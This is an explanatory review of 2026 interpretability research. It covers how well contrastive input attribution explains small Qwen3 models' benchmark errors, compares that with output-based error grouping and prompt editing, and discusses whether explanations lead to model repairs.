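In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested input attributions on realistic failures, using 926 errors that small Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks. For each error, they looked for the first wrong token and a better alternative, then used the difference between the two tokens' logits as a contrastive target for attribution.

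They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the difference in logits among the activations in the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input tokens. If the attributions to the input didn't explain the error, the researchers drew a graph of how the contributions moved between tokens and layers.

In one example, a user asked for a trip itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed "In the land of thy golden halls" with a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted against the comma, as it clearly did in a model with 4 billion parameters, but it didn't in the smallest model. Tan and colleagues call this underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

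The method applies to only 21% of the 926 errors. The researchers required that swapping in the alternative token lead the model to a correct answer, and for most errors they could find no such token or failed at another step. The table combines these rates with counts of explained cases from the paper's checks on its annotators. The last column is a rough estimate because it assumes that the counted cases are typical.

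| Benchmark | Errors | Suitable for analysis | Explained, of the cases counted | Implied share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% | 18 of 21 | about 18% |
| EvalPlus (writing code) | 270 | 19.6% | 36 of 53 | about 13% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 91 | 40.7% | 5 of 16 | about 13% |
| GAIA2 (long tasks with software tools) | 300 | 17.0% | a majority, with no count | about 9% to 17% |

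Mathematics was the hardest to explain. In one case the model calculated 1.0175 to the power of 20 as about 1.4, then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The fault lies in the calculation, so knowing which words of the prompt influenced the digit doesn't help.

"Explained" here means that the researchers saw a recognizable pattern in the attributions. Before discussing their definitions, two annotators agreed on the pattern in only 39% of cases on IFEval, 40% on MATH and 58% on EvalPlus. Afterward, they agreed on 83% of a new set of EvalPlus cases. This agreement suggests that they could apply the same rules, but not that the rules identify the real cause.

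A better check was to mask the tokens that most favored the mistake. Masking an average of 1.7 tokens made the model abandon the wrong token in all 60 sampled errors. Choosing tokens by the plain gradient instead required masking 3.7 on average and worked in 97% of cases. The highlighted tokens therefore supported the mistake, though it would help to know how many random tokens one would have to mask for the same effect.

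However, this check doesn't test the most common diagnosis. If the model wrote a comma because it gave too little weight to the word "commas", masking other words doesn't show that more weight would have prevented the error. A direct test would be to repeat or emphasize the instruction and see whether the comma disappears.

Tan and colleagues also found that larger models corrected many of the errors, and that the attributions shifted towards the better token when they did. They take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But much of the shift is expected, because the attributions roughly add up to the difference in logits, so many of them have to change when that difference changes sign. A more informative result is that the instructions counted against the error in the larger models but not in the smallest one.

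The paper recommends using attributions to improve prompts and to guide further training. It doesn't report testing either use on a model, so it offers a way to diagnose some errors but no evidence that attributions help fix them.

### Sorting errors by what the model wrote

A developer with 926 errors may not want to examine each one token by token, and can instead read the outputs, group similar errors and count them. CLEAR, a tool from 2025, does this using only the outputs, so it suits closed models and doesn't require an error to begin at a single identifiable token. In principle, such a tool could have sorted all 926 errors, including the 79% that were unsuitable for contrastive attribution.

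Tan and colleagues object that studying behavior shows what fails but not why, since the same mistake can have different causes. For example, a group labeled "misstates what a function returns" might contain both errors caused by misleading names and simple arithmetic mistakes. Better training data might fix one kind but not the other.

That is a fair objection to grouping alone, but not to every method that doesn't examine the model's internals. CHIVE edited prompts and counted answers to establish that parameter names misled Gemma, without using any activations. A developer could combine the two approaches by grouping the errors first, then testing prompt edits on a few errors from each of the largest groups. Tan and colleagues didn't compare their method with either approach, so there is no direct evidence on which would lead to a repair soonest.

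Grouping errors may also be all a developer needs. If a fifth of a chatbot's errors are answers in the wrong format, the developer can add an example of the right format to the prompt and count the errors again, without learning why the model made them.

### From a cause to a repair

Knowing the cause of a failure sometimes lets a user work around it. Someone who understands Gemma's mistake can rename the parameters before asking about the function. But the model is unchanged and will misread the next function with misleading names. To fix that, its developers would have to train it on many such functions and check that it still reads ordinary ones correctly.

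In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations should meet scientific standards and cite two model repairs as examples of what is possible. One used a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts expert-chosen concepts, such as joint narrowing in a knee X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. Performance improved significantly after experts edited the model's predictions.

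This is evidence that an explanation can lead to a better answer. But it comes from medical images, and it was possible because the developers had built the model around concepts that people can correct. A team using a ready-made language model can't make such corrections. Each correction also applies only to the X-ray being reviewed, so the model may make the same mistake on the next one. Lee and colleagues add that concepts chosen for one task don't easily transfer to another.

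The other repair is closer to what toolkits offer. A project called Sieve used sparse autoencoders trained on code to identify and change a language model's internal features related to regular expressions. Regular expressions are compact formulas for matching patterns in text. According to Lee and colleagues, the intervention improved the code the model wrote. The success is narrow, because a regular expression is easy to recognize and developers can test automatically whether the code works.

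Lee and colleagues think such repairs often fail. Changing a feature may affect several behaviors, or work on one input but not on a similar one. Researchers found a feature for refusing requests by training a sparse autoencoder on chat conversations, but the feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text. A harmful association removed by suppressing a feature might return in a different kind of text. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and concept bottleneck models, and find that none fully meets their standards of being falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

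The same paper describes a well-documented fault that researchers found and repaired without looking inside a model. Textual entailment models could often give the right answer when given only one of the two sentences they were meant to compare, which meant that the datasets contained shortcuts. Researchers filtered out the easy examples, collected harder ones and changed how they trained the models, and several of these methods reduced the reliance on shortcuts.

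Later work showed that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily use the shortcuts available to a model that sees only one. So the researchers who found a flaw in the data still had to test whether a particular model relied on it.
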